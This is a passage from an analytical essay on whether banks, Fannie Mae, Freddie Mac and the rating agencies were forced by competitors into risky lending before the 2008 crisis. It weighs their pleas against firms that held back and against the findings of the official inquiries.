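In 2004 Vanasek asked the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, to take out a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* disowning common industry practices, such as subprime loans for the whole price of a house. Vanasek acknowledged that the bank would lose some market share and loan officers. He says he never got an answer. Vanasek had his own reputation to protect by 2010, but his proposal is still useful evidence that a senior insider had considered what the bank would lose by holding back alone and judged that it could bear the loss.

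In March 2005 Killinger wrote to Vanasek that he had never seen such a high-risk housing market, and that buyers' confidence in their local prices "typically signifies a bubble". He expected trouble managing high prices, competitors' looser standards and "our need to grow the balance sheet". Of these, only the looser standards came from rivals. Washington Mutual's own plans created the need to grow, and by Vanasek's account they had gone badly. The bank had tried commercial lending, then opened as many as 250 branches in a year, then tried to become the cheapest mortgage producer. When all three disappointed, it turned to subprime lending in mid-2005.

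These failures give the plea a little support, since Washington Mutual had looked for other ways to grow, but it could also have stayed a smaller, duller bank. Killinger (2010) told the senators in *Written Statement of Kerry K. Killinger* that the bank had produced solid financial results for most of his 18 years in charge. High-risk loans rose from 19 percent of its new lending in 2003 to 55 percent in 2006, according to Senate figures reported by HousingWire. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

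### Fannie Mae's two choices

Fannie Mae had a stronger case. It was a shareholder-owned company with a government charter, and it bought home loans from lenders, guaranteed them and resold them as securities. The charter confined it to American housing, so it could not move into another business when that market became dangerous. Its smaller rival, Freddie Mac, had a similar charter.

In June 2005 Thomas Lund, who ran Fannie Mae's single-family business, gave senior colleagues a presentation about the spread of riskier mortgages. "We face two stark choices," he told them: stay the course, or "meet the market where the market is". The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Role of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Financial Crisis* (2009), the record of a December 2008 hearing, quotes much of the presentation. Staying the course would protect loan quality. Meeting the market,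 according to the committee chairman's summary, would mean higher credit losses, less stable earnings and "increased exposure to unknown risks".

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Lund also said openly that he expected caution to bring lower volumes, revenues and earnings, a shrinking market share and weaker ties with key customers, but he did not list bankruptcy among the consequences.

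Daniel Mudd, Fannie Mae's former chief executive, told the commission's staff in March 2010 that, as best he could recall, the company's market share had fallen from the mid-50s to the mid-to-high 20s, in percent (Morain, 2010, *Memorandum for the Record*). Lenders were selling Wall Street loans that Fannie Mae did not want, and some of the new products were created specifically to bypass it. Mudd reasoned that a company whose share falls to zero has no business left. But he also wondered at the time how much of the lost business was worth having, and concluded that the answer was mixed.

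Fannie Mae's customers also pressed it to take on riskier loans. Countrywide sold it more loans than anyone else, and the *New York Times* reported in October 2008 that Mozilo had threatened to take his business away unless Fannie Mae bought Countrywide's riskier ones. Mudd said he did not remember that particular conversation, but that customers raised the subject often and that in finance nobody needs to add "or else".

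Citigroup was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie Mae. In July 2005 its executives told Fannie Mae's board that staying the course "was not an option" and proposed that Fannie Mae guarantee subprime and Alt-A loans. (Alt-A borrowers had better credit records than subprime borrowers, but their loans had other weaknesses, often unverified income.) Over the next two years Citigroup increased its sales to Fannie Mae by more than a quarter and more than tripled its sales of interest-only mortgages. Mudd recalled that Prince attended one of the bank's presentations to the board. So two years before the dancing interview, Prince's bank was telling Fannie Mae that it could not stay out of the boom, and Citigroup stood to profit if Fannie Mae agreed.

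Lund recommended a compromise of keeping the current strategy for now while building the ability to compete in riskier loans. He told the commission that the board accepted this, but internal reports show that purchases of riskier loans were soon rising. In January 2006 Robert Levin, a senior executive, proposed to "increase our penetration into subprime", and the board approved the next month. By that July the strategy was to say "yes" to customers by buying more subprime and Alt-A loans, according to *Highlights from the Cambridge Senior Management Group Offsite* (Friend, 2006), a set of notes from a management retreat.

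The same notes make it hard to believe that Fannie Mae's survival was at risk. Managers expected profits to grow slowly because margins were shrinking. But each business earned more than its cost of capital, and the company held twice the capital its own risk estimates called for. As it generated more cash, managers would have to decide how to distribute the excess, for example by buying back shares. They also complained that the company's prices for guaranteeing loans were "too conservative".

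Mark Winer, who modeled those prices, thought they were too low for Alt-A loans. He recalled Levin asking him, "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?" Levin was reasoning like Keynes's conventional banker, but he also put the burden of proof on the person who disagreed with the market. Fannie Mae's regulator later wrote that the company had charged less than its models indicated because it wanted market share.

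According to National Mortgage News, Lund told investors in 2007 that the market had turned in Fannie Mae's favor because the company had stayed away from subprime and other risky products. Fannie Mae had bought fewer such loans than Wall Street, but its managers had spent the previous year trying to buy more and continued to do so. The company lost $2.1 billion in 2007. On September 7, 2008, the Treasury took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made up to $200 billion available to support them.

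Mudd made the same plea afterward, arguing in his written testimony that the two companies had to deal with "the market as it was, not as they wished it" (Mudd, 2010). He and Levin again pointed to competition from Wall Street at the hearing that April (Courthouse News, *Ex-Fannie Mae Execs Say Competition Led to Crisis*). Republicans in Congress instead blamed political pressure to lend to poorer families, which the government had turned into numerical housing goals. The goals did lead Fannie Mae to buy some loans it would otherwise have refused. But the commission questioned dozens of Fannie Mae's staff and regulators about this, and all but two denied that the goals were the main reason for its riskier purchases.

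Freddie Mac described its motive in milder terms. Its strategic plan of March 2007 recommended buying subprime and Alt-A loans, citing "pressure on the franchise" and the "risk of falling below our return aspirations". Three years earlier, its chief risk officer had urged the company to stop buying loans made without checking borrowers' income or assets, and the company had fired him.

### Banks that wanted a higher place

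At Merrill Lynch the pressure came from a league table, which ranks banks by the value of the deals they arrange. Christopher Ricciardi, hired in 2003 to build Merrill's CDO business, took it to the top before leaving in February 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*, a chapter on the last stage of the boom, describes what followed under the heading "Whatever it takes." By a colleague's account, Dow Kim, a senior executive, told the remaining team to do whatever it took to be number one. Kim did not recall the conversation, but said he had wanted to reassure people that Merrill was still committed to the business.

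In early 2006 the insurer AIG was cutting back its insurance of subprime CDOs, so the banks that made them had to carry more of the risk themselves. Merrill kept producing CDOs and kept more of the super-senior layers, although falling to second place in the CDO rankings would not have threatened the firm. It also bought First Franklin, a subprime lender, for $1.3 billion. In October 2007 it wrote down $7.9 billion on CDOs and subprime mortgages, and its chief executive, Stan O'Neal, left within days. Bank of America bought Merrill too, in a deal struck over the weekend that Lehman Brothers failed.

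The Swiss bank UBS was trying to catch up with its rivals. Its April 2008 report to shareholders described a 2005 review with outside consultants, which found that the bank's biggest gap with competitors was in bonds and related trading. UBS had been slipping down the rankings in that business since 2002. According to BBC News (2008), the bank admitted that its growth plan for 2006 to 2011 had included a large increase in riskier assets. It did not claim that its rivals had forced the plan on it.

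*Subprime Crisis* (2008), an investigation by UBS's regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, found that the bank's directors had publicly promised to make its investment bank a market leader but had little appetite for risk. They repeatedly turned down deals and higher risk limits in leveraged finance, the business that Prince thought a major bank could not pull back from on its own. UBS expanded in mortgage securities instead, because their top ratings made them look safe.

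UBS was trying to catch up with its rivals, but by the third quarter of 2006 some of them had begun to reduce their exposure to American housing. UBS's bond managers saw the housing market getting worse but still believed their strategy carried little risk, and in May 2007 they were drafting plans for further growth. UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior CDO layers when the crisis began. By mid-2008 it had written down about $42.8 billion in total, roughly half of it on those layers. The investigators found no sign that managers had knowingly taken the risk for the sake of a bonus. The managers had not seen the danger, which makes UBS's mortgage losses resemble Citigroup's.

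The Swiss regulator also concluded that, toward the end of the boom, the CDO business worked only as long as banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the super-senior layers that outside investors did not want. This weakens the argument that somebody else would have done the deals. If one of the three had stopped, the other two would have had to take on tens of billions of dollars more, and it is far from clear that they could have.

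### The rating agencies

Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that borrowers will not repay. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, dominated the business, and bond issuers paid them. Many investors would not or could not buy the main layers of a mortgage security unless those layers had the agencies' top grade, AAA.

A rating agency's most valuable decision was how much "credit support" to require, meaning the share of a mortgage pool that had to sit in layers below AAA. Suppose a bank has a $1 billion pool. If one agency requires 10 percent support, the bank can sell $900 million as AAA, but if another requires 12 percent, it can sell only $880 million. If the lower layers pay investors 2 percentage points more interest, the stricter requirement costs the bank $400,000 a year. The bank could show the pool to several agencies, compare their preliminary answers and hire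 the more lenient ones. A typical deal needed two ratings, so the bank could always drop one of the three agencies.

In May 2004, a Standard & Poor's employee reported that the agency had lost a "huge" mortgage deal for the Japanese bank Mizuho because it had required at least 10 percent more support than Moody's. The employee was more worried about losing future deals. In August, another employee wrote that a group was meeting to discuss changing the criteria for real estate CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". That threat had no bearing on the risk of default, which the criteria were supposed to measure.

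Moody's blamed its competitors. Raymond McDaniel, its chief executive, told managers in September 2007 that Standard & Poor's and Fitch "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and gave investment grades to almost everything. He said Moody's had refused to rate some of the lower layers, and nobody cared because the deals went ahead without its ratings. Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that investment banks threatened to take their business elsewhere "all the time".

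McDaniel went further in a presentation to his board that October. He argued that the market punished good ratings because work went to the agency that demanded the least credit support. "Unchecked, competition on this basis can place the entire financial system at risk," he warned. By then the mass downgrades had begun, and the agencies eventually cut more than 90 percent of the AAA subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk.

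His argument shows that an honest agency would lose deals, but not that it would fail. Moody's revenue from rating mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, and for several years it had the highest profit margin of any company in the S&P 500. The rest of its income came largely from rating ordinary companies and governments, whose bonds would still have needed ratings. An agency also risked much less than a lender by joining in, because investors bore the losses on what it rated.

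### Survival or ambition?

Most of the pressures in these documents were ambitions, such as reaching first place or growing faster, rather than threats to survival. A firm can miss such a target and still be in business the next year, whereas a threat to survival would eventually leave it without enough business to carry on.

| Pressure | Firms | What holding back put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Losing customers | Fannie Mae, Moody's, Standard & Poor's | Possibly the whole business, in the long run, at Fannie Mae; fees from a fast-growing line at the agencies |
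| Losing staff | Washington Mutual, Citigroup | Some loan officers at Washington Mutual; by Prince's account, the entire buyout team at Citigroup |
| Falling in the rankings | Countrywide, Merrill Lynch, UBS | Position relative to other firms |
| Missing growth targets | Washington Mutual, Freddie Mac, UBS | Growth in earnings, and probably the share price |

Losing customers comes closest to a real threat, and Fannie Mae's fear of it was reasonable in 2005. Its market share had roughly halved, it could not enter another line of business, and nobody knew how long the boom would last. If the boom had lasted another decade, a cautious Fannie Mae might have shrunk to very little. But the company had enough capital to wait a few years and find out, and Lund himself had recommended studying whether the change was temporary.

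Losing staff can threaten a bank's survival if enough people leave, but only Prince claimed that this would happen. The rankings are the weakest excuse because they are relative, and a bank does not lose money just by falling to third. They are also a strong argument for a common rule, since a limit that shrank every bank's CDO business equally would have left the order unchanged.

The firms set their own growth targets. Investors encouraged these targets, and Vanasek thought executives made bad judgments because they wanted to satisfy Wall Street every quarter. But a board can lower its target without its competitors' agreement.

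Several of these firms were also the competition that the others complained about. Washington Mutual's loan officers threatened to leave for Countrywide. Countrywide and Citigroup pressed Fannie Mae to buy riskier loans, and its purchases made it easier for lenders to keep making them. Each company could truthfully point to pressure from another, but Countrywide and Citigroup made up a good part of the market they said they had to follow.

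## Did any firm hold back, and what did it cost?

Citigroup held back in one part of the mortgage business but pushed ahead in another. Prince wrote in his August 2007 letter to the directors that the American consumer business "consciously did not originate these aggressive products", while the investment bank underwrote securities backed by other lenders' subprime loans. When investigators from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission read the sentence aloud in 2010, he asked them to treat its two halves separately and added that the consumer business almost always sold the mortgages it bought to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

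The consumer business could have pleaded competitive necessity as easily as other lenders, since Countrywide and others were ready to serve the customers it turned away. It held back anyway, and Citigroup still had the best six months in its history in early 2007. It is harder to see why the investment bank needed to take part. An internal presentation from September 2007 showed that its CDO volume grew by 50 percent from 2005 to 2006 but its CDO revenue by only 30 percent, so it was earning about 13 percent less for the same volume. If the business really was too small for anyone to report on to Prince, as he testified, Citigroup could have done without it.

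Regulators may deserve some credit for the caution Prince described. In 2000 Citigroup bought Associates First, then the country's second-largest subprime lender. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts, Citigroup later paid a record civil settlement to the Federal Trade Commission over deceptive lending at Associates. The Federal Reserve then penalized the business that had absorbed Associates, partly for turning personal loans into home equity loans without properly checking whether borrowers could repay. Given this history, Prince's sentence could be true only of the newer, more aggressive mortgages.

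### Eleven firms in the same market

Soon after the turmoil began, supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States compared eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms. They chose some that had fared well and some that had fared badly, sent them all the same questionnaire, and met their senior managers in November 2007. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) reports the results without naming the firms.

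Some firms saw the risks growing and limited them. Others saw the risks and accepted them, and the rest did not see them in time. Only firms that knowingly accepted the risks can plead necessity, and they have to explain how some of their competitors were able to limit theirs.

The findings on leveraged loans bear most directly on Prince's claim. Banks had traditionally kept the right to withdraw from a loan, or change its price, if markets worsened before the deal closed, but during the boom they increasingly gave this up. Suppose a bank promised in May to lend $1 billion at 7 percent, and by July investors would buy such loans only at 9 percent. Without that right, the bank had to lend at 7 percent and then keep the loan or sell it at a loss. The private equity firm could wait to see how markets moved, and would hold the bank to its promise when keeping it cost the bank the most.

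As these protections disappeared, some banks ignored their own limits on such lending. Others had the same information and reduced the number and kinds of deals they would finance. The supervisors found that several firms that scaled back as standards fell had avoided significant trouble.

Prince's fear of losing his bankers is a reason to keep the business open, but not to make as many loans as possible or to give up the right to withdraw. A bank that did half as many deals would still have had work for its bankers, although it would have paid them less and some would probably have left. The supervisors describe firms that took this middle course, which Prince did not discuss in his explanation.

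The study does not settle the matter, because it gives no figures for the fees or staff these firms lost. It also gives the plea some support, since firms with large unexpected losses had typically been under short-term pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading position, and nearly all eleven had let their trading businesses take more market risk.

Some of the more cautious firms had also stayed out of CDO warehousing, the business of buying and holding mortgage securities until there are enough to make a CDO. They judged that the profits did not justify the risk of having to fund those securities when nobody else would. Better-performing firms charged each business for this risk. Suppose a trading desk earns $2 million a year for promising to provide $1 billion if investors withdraw. The promise looks profitable until the bank's treasurer charges the desk $3 million a year for keeping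 that cash available. The desk then loses money on the promise and has its own reason to turn down the business, so the chief executive doesn't have to step in.

The supervisors warned that the turmoil was continuing when they finished their first study. Its results ran only to the end of 2007, and much worse followed. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* explains that later events led the group to interview thirteen firms at the end of 2008. A firm that looked careful in the first study may not have looked careful a year later.

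### Firms that gave something up

Thomas Stanton, who had spent a year on the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, sent the Federal Reserve a comparison of twelve firms (Stanton 2012). He said four had come through the crisis (Wells Fargo, Toronto Dominion, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs) and eight had not, though he listed nine in the second group. One of the nine was Citigroup, which survived with taxpayers' help. He thought the difference lay in how the firms made decisions, above all in whether people who wanted to do deals had to argue with people responsible for risk.

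Wells Fargo refused to make option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let the borrower pay less than the interest due each month and added the unpaid interest to the debt. John Stumpf, the chief executive, told the commission that refusing them had been hard: "we did lose revenue, and we did lose volume." Mark Oman, who ran home and consumer finance, said the bank lost market share from 2004 to 2006 because of this caution. By Stumpf's account, Wells Fargo also checked whether borrowers could afford the full interest rate on an adjustable mortgage, not just the low introductory rate. Borrowers who could afford only the introductory rate presumably went elsewhere. But Wells Fargo did make subprime loans, so it held back from only part of the market.

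Edmund Clark, chief executive of the Canadian bank Toronto Dominion, announced in its 2005 annual report that the bank would leave its global structured products business, which included CDOs and interest-rate derivatives. He called the short-term cost regrettable, and the bank took significant losses as it unwound its positions in 2005 and 2006. Clark later recalled that leaving structured products meant having "analysts write that you're an idiot". The bank also let its American loan book grow more slowly than the market for a couple of years. In September 2007 it reported that it had no exposure to American subprime mortgages or CDOs.

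Clark has a doctorate in economics and spent several hours a week with experts learning what his traders were buying and selling, but he said "the whole thing didn't make common sense to me." He closed the business because he thought the bank shouldn't be in one he did not understand, and he did not claim to have predicted the crash. Closing it also meant giving up the team that ran it, which was the loss Prince most feared.

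The main cost of JPMorgan Chase's caution was lower returns. Jamie Dimon, who became chief executive at the end of 2005, kept more capital than regulators required and called this a "fortress balance sheet", though not all shareholders approved. Extra capital makes a bank safer but lowers its return if profit stays the same. A bank that earns $12 billion on $100 billion of shareholders' capital has a return of 12 percent. With $120 billion of capital and the same profit, its return is 10 percent.

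JPMorgan also reduced its subprime exposure from 2006. Retail staff who handled its mortgages saw more borrowers falling behind and told the investment bank, which began selling mortgage assets instead of buying them. But JPMorgan was not careful everywhere. Dimon testified that it stopped taking loans from independent mortgage brokers after finding that those loans lost more than twice as much as the ones it made itself. In 2008 it went back into the mortgage market, thinking that house prices had reached the bottom, and lost a few billion dollars.

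Goldman Sachs changed course within a few weeks. On December 5, 2006, Dan Sparks, the head of its mortgage department, emailed senior colleagues that the subprime market was getting hit hard and that the department had lost $20 million that day. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, called a meeting, and the firm decided to reduce its bet on mortgages. In January and February 2007 it bought protection against losses, closed facilities it had used to hold mortgages, and sold its mortgage holdings faster. The protection was expensive, and Goldman gave up profits on a position that had looked attractive.

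Goldman protected itself without leaving the market. Its officials described it as a moving company, not a storage company, meaning that it aimed to sell securities rather than keep them. This did little to protect others, since someone had to own what Goldman sold. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the greatest CDO losses fell on firms that had kept the top layers, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS. In the two-bank example, a bank that stays out prevents losses by making fewer bad loans, while a bank that makes the loans and sells them in time prevents only its own losses.

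Goldman's sales also led to charges against it. It sold investors a CDO without telling them that Paulson & Co., a hedge fund betting that the CDO would fail, had helped choose its assets. (The fund had no connection with the Treasury secretary.) Goldman paid $550 million to settle in July 2010. Ira Wagner, who ran the CDO group at Bear Stearns, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had turned down the fund's proposal because it would encourage Paulson to pick the worst assets. Bear Stearns held back on that deal but still collapsed in 2008, and JPMorgan bought it.

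The commission also found a firm that stopped on principle. PIMCO, a large investment company, had one of the country's biggest businesses managing CDOs, choosing their assets in return for fees. It announced that it would take on no new deals, partly because the quality of mortgage securities was falling. Scott Simon, a managing director, told an industry conference that PIMCO would not hurt clients or damage its reputation to earn fees. Armand Pastine of Maxim Group, a competitor, replied that pulling out of a viable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, and rating agencies cut the other six to junk.

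PIMCO's decision did not stop the boom. According to Citigroup, CDO volume rose 95 percent from 2005 to 2006. This somewhat supports the claim that others would do the deals anyway, although PIMCO only managed CDOs and did not keep the super-senior layers that the business had trouble selling.

### The trouble with picking survivors

Hindsight is an obvious weakness of these comparisons. Stanton knew which firms had come through the crisis before he looked for what they had in common, and it is easy to find good judgment in a firm that has done well. The supervisors interviewed managers in November 2007, when everybody involved knew who had lost money. If the housing boom had lasted until 2010, analysts would probably have cited Toronto Dominion's exit as an expensive mistake.

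Wells Fargo shows how quickly such judgments can change. In June 2008 Stumpf said that his bank had avoided the industry's worst problems largely because its culture put the customer first. He resigned after a scandal over fraudulent sales practices came to light in 2016, and the House Financial Services Committee Republicans later wrote that the bank had failed to adopt even the industry's most common risk management practices. Wells Fargo may still have been right about option ARMs, but its culture was probably not the reason, and a study in 2017 would probably not have held the bank up as an example.

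Luck also played a part. JPMorgan's return to mortgages in 2008 was a misjudgment, which it could absorb because it had held back earlier. In September 2008, nervous clients withdrew money from Goldman. It raised about $11 billion, some of it from the investor Warren Buffett on terms generous to him, and became a bank holding company, which gave it the visible backing of the Federal Reserve. Without that support, its caution over mortgages might not have saved it.

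Hindsight is less of a problem in judging the plea than in judging Stanton's advice on management, which is good only if the survivors' habits caused their survival. The plea is about what a firm could withstand during the boom. Wells Fargo lost market share from 2004 and Toronto Dominion started closing a business in 2005, and both were still large, independent banks in the summer of 2007, before the crash had rewarded them. Even if they were cautious for bad reasons, or just lucky about the timing, they had shown that a bank could hold back for two or three years and survive.

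An example of a bank that stayed cautious and failed or lost its independence before the crash could still support the plea of competitive necessity. Neither Stanton nor the supervisors name one, but their method could hardly have found it, because a cautious lender that a competitor had bought in 2005 would not appear among the world's largest firms in 2007.

The survivors also had other sources of income. Wells Fargo was a very large consumer lender, Toronto Dominion had its ordinary banking business, and PIMCO managed money for investors who had nothing to do with CDOs. Their experience is not very relevant to Fannie Mae, which had lost about half its market share and could not enter another business, but it is much more relevant to Citigroup, which had a large international business and an American consumer business to rely on while it waited.

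Some people did lose their jobs or influence for being cautious. Stanton notes that Freddie Mac fired its chief risk officer and Lehman Brothers moved its own to a less important post. At the insurer AIG, the unit taking the biggest risks denied the chief risk officer access to information. These people lost out to their own bosses and colleagues, who were sometimes chasing market share, and the firms might have survived if they had listened to them. Stanton mentions no chief executive whose board removed him for being too careful. Clark, Dimon and Stumpf kept their jobs through the boom, while the boards of UBS and Merrill Lynch parted with their chief executives only after large losses appeared.

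### How much did caution cost?

The best figures come from a study of large banks in several countries by the economists Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, which Stanton quotes. They ranked the banks by share performance during the crisis and compared the worst-performing quarter of them with the best.

| Banks, grouped by performance in the crisis | Average share return in 2006 | Average share return during the crisis |
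|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | +33.07% | -87.44% |
| Best quarter | +7.80% | -16.58% |

The 2006 column shows why chief executives felt pressed. An investor who put $100 into each group at the start of that year would have ended it with about $133 in the first and $108 in the second, and would have wanted to know why the second had done so much worse. If we apply the crisis returns to those sums and leave out the months in between, the $133 shrinks to about $17 and the $108 to about $90.

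The difference of 25 percentage points in 2006 is large, but it is only a rough guide to the cost of caution. The economists sorted banks by what happened to them later, not by whether they had declined risky business, and some of the slower banks may have lagged for reasons other than caution. Banks with more capital and more deposits also did better in the crisis, and a bank's deposits depend partly on what kind of bank it is. Still, the slower group made money for its shareholders in 2006. Falling behind can cost a chief executive his bonus, but these banks were not failing.

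The named firms had the same kinds of losses, giving up revenue, market share, some return on capital and the good opinion of analysts. Nobody has converted these losses into the units of the two-bank example, where a rival's lending compelled a bank to lend only if holding back cost more than 4. But every one of these firms could bear its losses for years, which puts their costs nearer the example's 3 than its 6.

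There is less evidence on buyout loans. None of Stanton's four firms was known mainly for refusing them, so the case against Prince rests on the firms that supervisors described without naming and on UBS, whose directors repeatedly turned down such deals. No bank in these studies stopped buyout lending completely for a year or two and then tried to rebuild its team, so Prince's claim about a full stop remains untested. His claim that Citigroup had to keep dancing is much weaker, because other banks slowed down.

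Cautious banks also recovered some of what they had given up. During the panic of 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic*, investors and uninsured depositors moved tens of billions of dollars out of banks with dangerous real estate holdings, such as Washington Mutual and Wachovia, and into others such as Wells Fargo and JPMorgan. JPMorgan took over Washington Mutual's operations. Wells Fargo had given up revenue by avoiding option ARMs, but it became one of the country's largest holders of them when it bought Wachovia in October 2008, because Wachovia had earlier bought Golden West, a major maker of those loans.

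## How did the official inquiries judge the plea?

Most official investigators accepted that competition had helped push banks into bad lending, but almost none accepted it as an excuse. They seldom ruled on the plea explicitly, because few bankers offered it as a formal defense. It appeared instead in testimony about lost customers, in old strategy papers, and in the complaint that everyone else was doing the same.

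### An avoidable crisis

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had the widest brief. Congress asked it to explain the domestic and global causes of the crisis and gave it broad powers to gather evidence. Six of its ten members backed the final report in January 2011, and the other four dissented.

The first conclusion of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority was that "this financial crisis was avoidable". The majority blamed human action and inaction, and listed warnings that people in finance and government had ignored, such as the rapid growth of risky subprime lending and the steep rise in household mortgage debt.

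A country can avoid a crisis that no single bank could have stopped, so this does not defeat the plea. The majority's main example of a missed chance was the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, which it alone had the power to do. They compared the result to a highway without speed limits. Prince had made a similar point to the investigators, telling them he did not think the crisis would have happened if regulators had controlled mortgage lending better.

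The majority came closer to addressing the plea when they assigned responsibility. They wrote that a few bad actors could not have caused a crisis of this size, but that not everyone was at fault, because "many firms and individuals did not participate in the excesses". They placed special responsibility on public leaders, regulators and the chief executives of the companies that failed, and added, "No one said 'no.'"

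Taken literally, that last sentence contradicts the one about firms that stayed out, and the commission's evidence includes people who said no. Gene Park, an executive at the insurer AIG, studied the mortgages behind the CDOs his unit was insuring and decided the business was "horrendous". By February 2006 he and others had persuaded their superiors to stop. Park says an investment banker at another firm told him plenty of others would replace AIG the day it dropped out.

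The banker was partly right, because CDO production continued. But it continued largely because banks such as Merrill Lynch kept more of the risk, rather than simply passing it to other insurers in AIG's place. AIG also stopped too slowly to save itself. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that it kept completing deals already under way and hardly hedged the ones it had made.

The commission treated competition as one cause among several. Its majority wrote that firms had designed their pay systems amid "cheap money, intense competition, and light regulation", and that these systems too often rewarded the quick deal. Competition also cut the fees of the managers who chose the assets in CDOs. Wing Chau, one of these managers, said fees on some types of deal fell by half. A manager who used to earn $1 million from one deal then had to do two to earn the same. This encouraged managers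 to produce more CDOs just as the mortgages behind them were getting worse.

Prince disputed that pay had distorted his own decisions. He told the investigators that he still owned nearly every Citigroup share he had ever received, and had watched the price fall from over $50 to 97 cents. He conceded that pay might have encouraged people who ran particular trading desks to act aggressively.

The commission's majority accepted the account of events given by executives at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but not the conclusion they drew from it. It found that the companies "followed rather than led Wall Street" and bought riskier loans to satisfy investors who expected growth, to regain market share and to secure generous pay. Fannie Mae's managers had described lost market share as a threat that narrowed their choices, but the majority listed regaining it among the companies' motives.

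### Citigroup and its regulators

The commission titled its account of Citigroup's CDO business "I do not believe we were powerless." The quotation comes from Timothy Geithner, who had run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the boom and was Treasury secretary when he testified. He was saying that he and others in leadership positions could have done more to prevent the crisis, so the heading is not a banker's admission that he could have stopped.

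The pages under the heading do describe competition. The largest banks competed for securities business by advertising how much of their own money they could put behind a sale. Citigroup kept the top layers of most of its CDOs, as its competitors did, but few were as aggressive. Citigroup rose from fourteenth to second among the banks that arranged CDOs.

The commission also heard that Citigroup valued those layers at prices no buyer would pay. Richard Bookstaber, a former head of risk management at the company, called this "a hidden subsidy of the CDO business". Suppose a bank spends $1 billion assembling a CDO, sells the lower layers for $415 million and keeps a $600 million top layer. If it values that layer at the full $600 million, it reports a profit of $15 million. If buyers would pay only 97 cents on the dollar, the layer is worth $582 million and the deal has lost $3 million. A bank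 can hardly say that competition forced it to pursue a profit that depended on its own valuation.

Citigroup's regulators disagreed about the company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised its main bank, told Citigroup during the boom that earnings growth had "taken precedence over risk management and internal control". The Federal Reserve, which supervised the parent company, was more lenient. It had banned Citigroup from new mergers because of its many regulatory problems, but lifted the ban the following year because it was satisfied with Prince's plan to overhaul risk management. The Comptroller's office later called this a turning point, after which attention to risk "gave way to business expansion and profits".

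The ban is weak evidence against the plea. It applied to Citigroup but not to its rivals, and Citigroup survived it comfortably. But it covered acquisitions rather than lending, so it did not test Prince's prediction about what would happen if his bankers had no buyout loans to make.

### The Federal Reserve's letter

The Federal Reserve was much harsher after the losses. In a letter to Citigroup's board on April 15, 2008, five months after Prince resigned, it cut its assessment of the company's risk management from satisfactory to fair. It wrote that senior management had let the drive for more revenue "eclipse proper management of risk" and that the risk managers had failed to act as a check.

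The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted a further criticism that the Federal Reserve sent to Pandit that April. Senior managers had given the business lines "largely unchallenged access to the balance sheet", and the company had won significant market share in several products, including leveraged finance. The Federal Reserve was therefore criticizing both the CDOs and leveraged finance, the business in which Prince had said he had to keep dancing, and it traced both to Citigroup's pursuit of revenue growth.

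When investigators read Prince parts of the letter in 2010, he said he had never seen it. He declined to react to the sentence about revenue growth, except to note that the Federal Reserve had staff "embedded" in the company. Earlier in the interview he had said that Citigroup did nothing that "wasn't fully transparent to the regulators". The letter also criticized management for failing to identify and assess its concentration of subprime risk. Prince thought people had known what the bank held, but he conceded that nobody had understood what it meant and added that "the Fed didn't either".

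He objected most strongly to the Federal Reserve's statement that senior management had discounted the "probability" that the mortgage market's troubles would badly damage Citigroup. He said this had been a remote possibility at best in the spring and summer of 2007. He pointed out that Citigroup's staff had left the super-senior layers out of their subprime total because they considered the chance of default tiny.

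Prince's criticism of the Federal Reserve was fair. The commission agreed that the New York Fed could have curbed Citigroup's excesses but had not, and a review by other Federal Reserve banks had found that its Citigroup team lacked resources. But the supervisor's inattention does not show that rivals had left the bank without a choice. Prince could easily have responded to the sentence about revenue growth by saying that Citigroup had to grow because everyone else was growing. Instead, he argued that the regulators had made the same mistake as the bank.

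### Two dissents

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, all Republican appointees, objected in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that the majority's American explanation could not account for an international event. Thomas was the commissioner who had compared Prince to a lemming. The three pointed out that Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia had housing bubbles too, and that large financial firms failed in Germany and Iceland under different rules. They put more weight on cheap credit. Savings from China and the oil-producing countries had flowed into America and Europe, and investors had come to accept low returns for taking risks. This boosted commercial property and leveraged loans as well as mortgages.

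These dissenters found that managers in a dozen countries made similar mistakes under shared conditions. That may seem to support the bankers' plea because it suggests widespread pressure, but it does not show that rivals compelled them. The dissenters compared a failure that spreads from firm to firm to the flu, and a shared mistake to food poisoning. Some of the firms got into trouble together because they had all bet heavily on housing.

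In discussing bank managers, Hennessey and colleagues mentioned rivals only once, writing that the managers had bet heavily on housing "while comforting themselves that their competitors were doing the same". That passage describes competitors as a reassurance to the managers, not a threat. The dissenters also reviewed testimony from former heads of Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Citigroup and AIG, which they summarized as a claim that the firm had been sound, that an unjustified panic had drained its cash, and that "it's not my fault". They found the claims of soundness "highly unpersuasive" and concluded that the executives "knew or should have known" they were risking their firms' survival.

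*Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later* (2016), a review by the Washington think tank R Street, summarizes this dissent as finding "plenty of blame to go around". That is accurate about the dissenters' ten causes, but they wrote more bluntly about chief executives than the phrase suggests.

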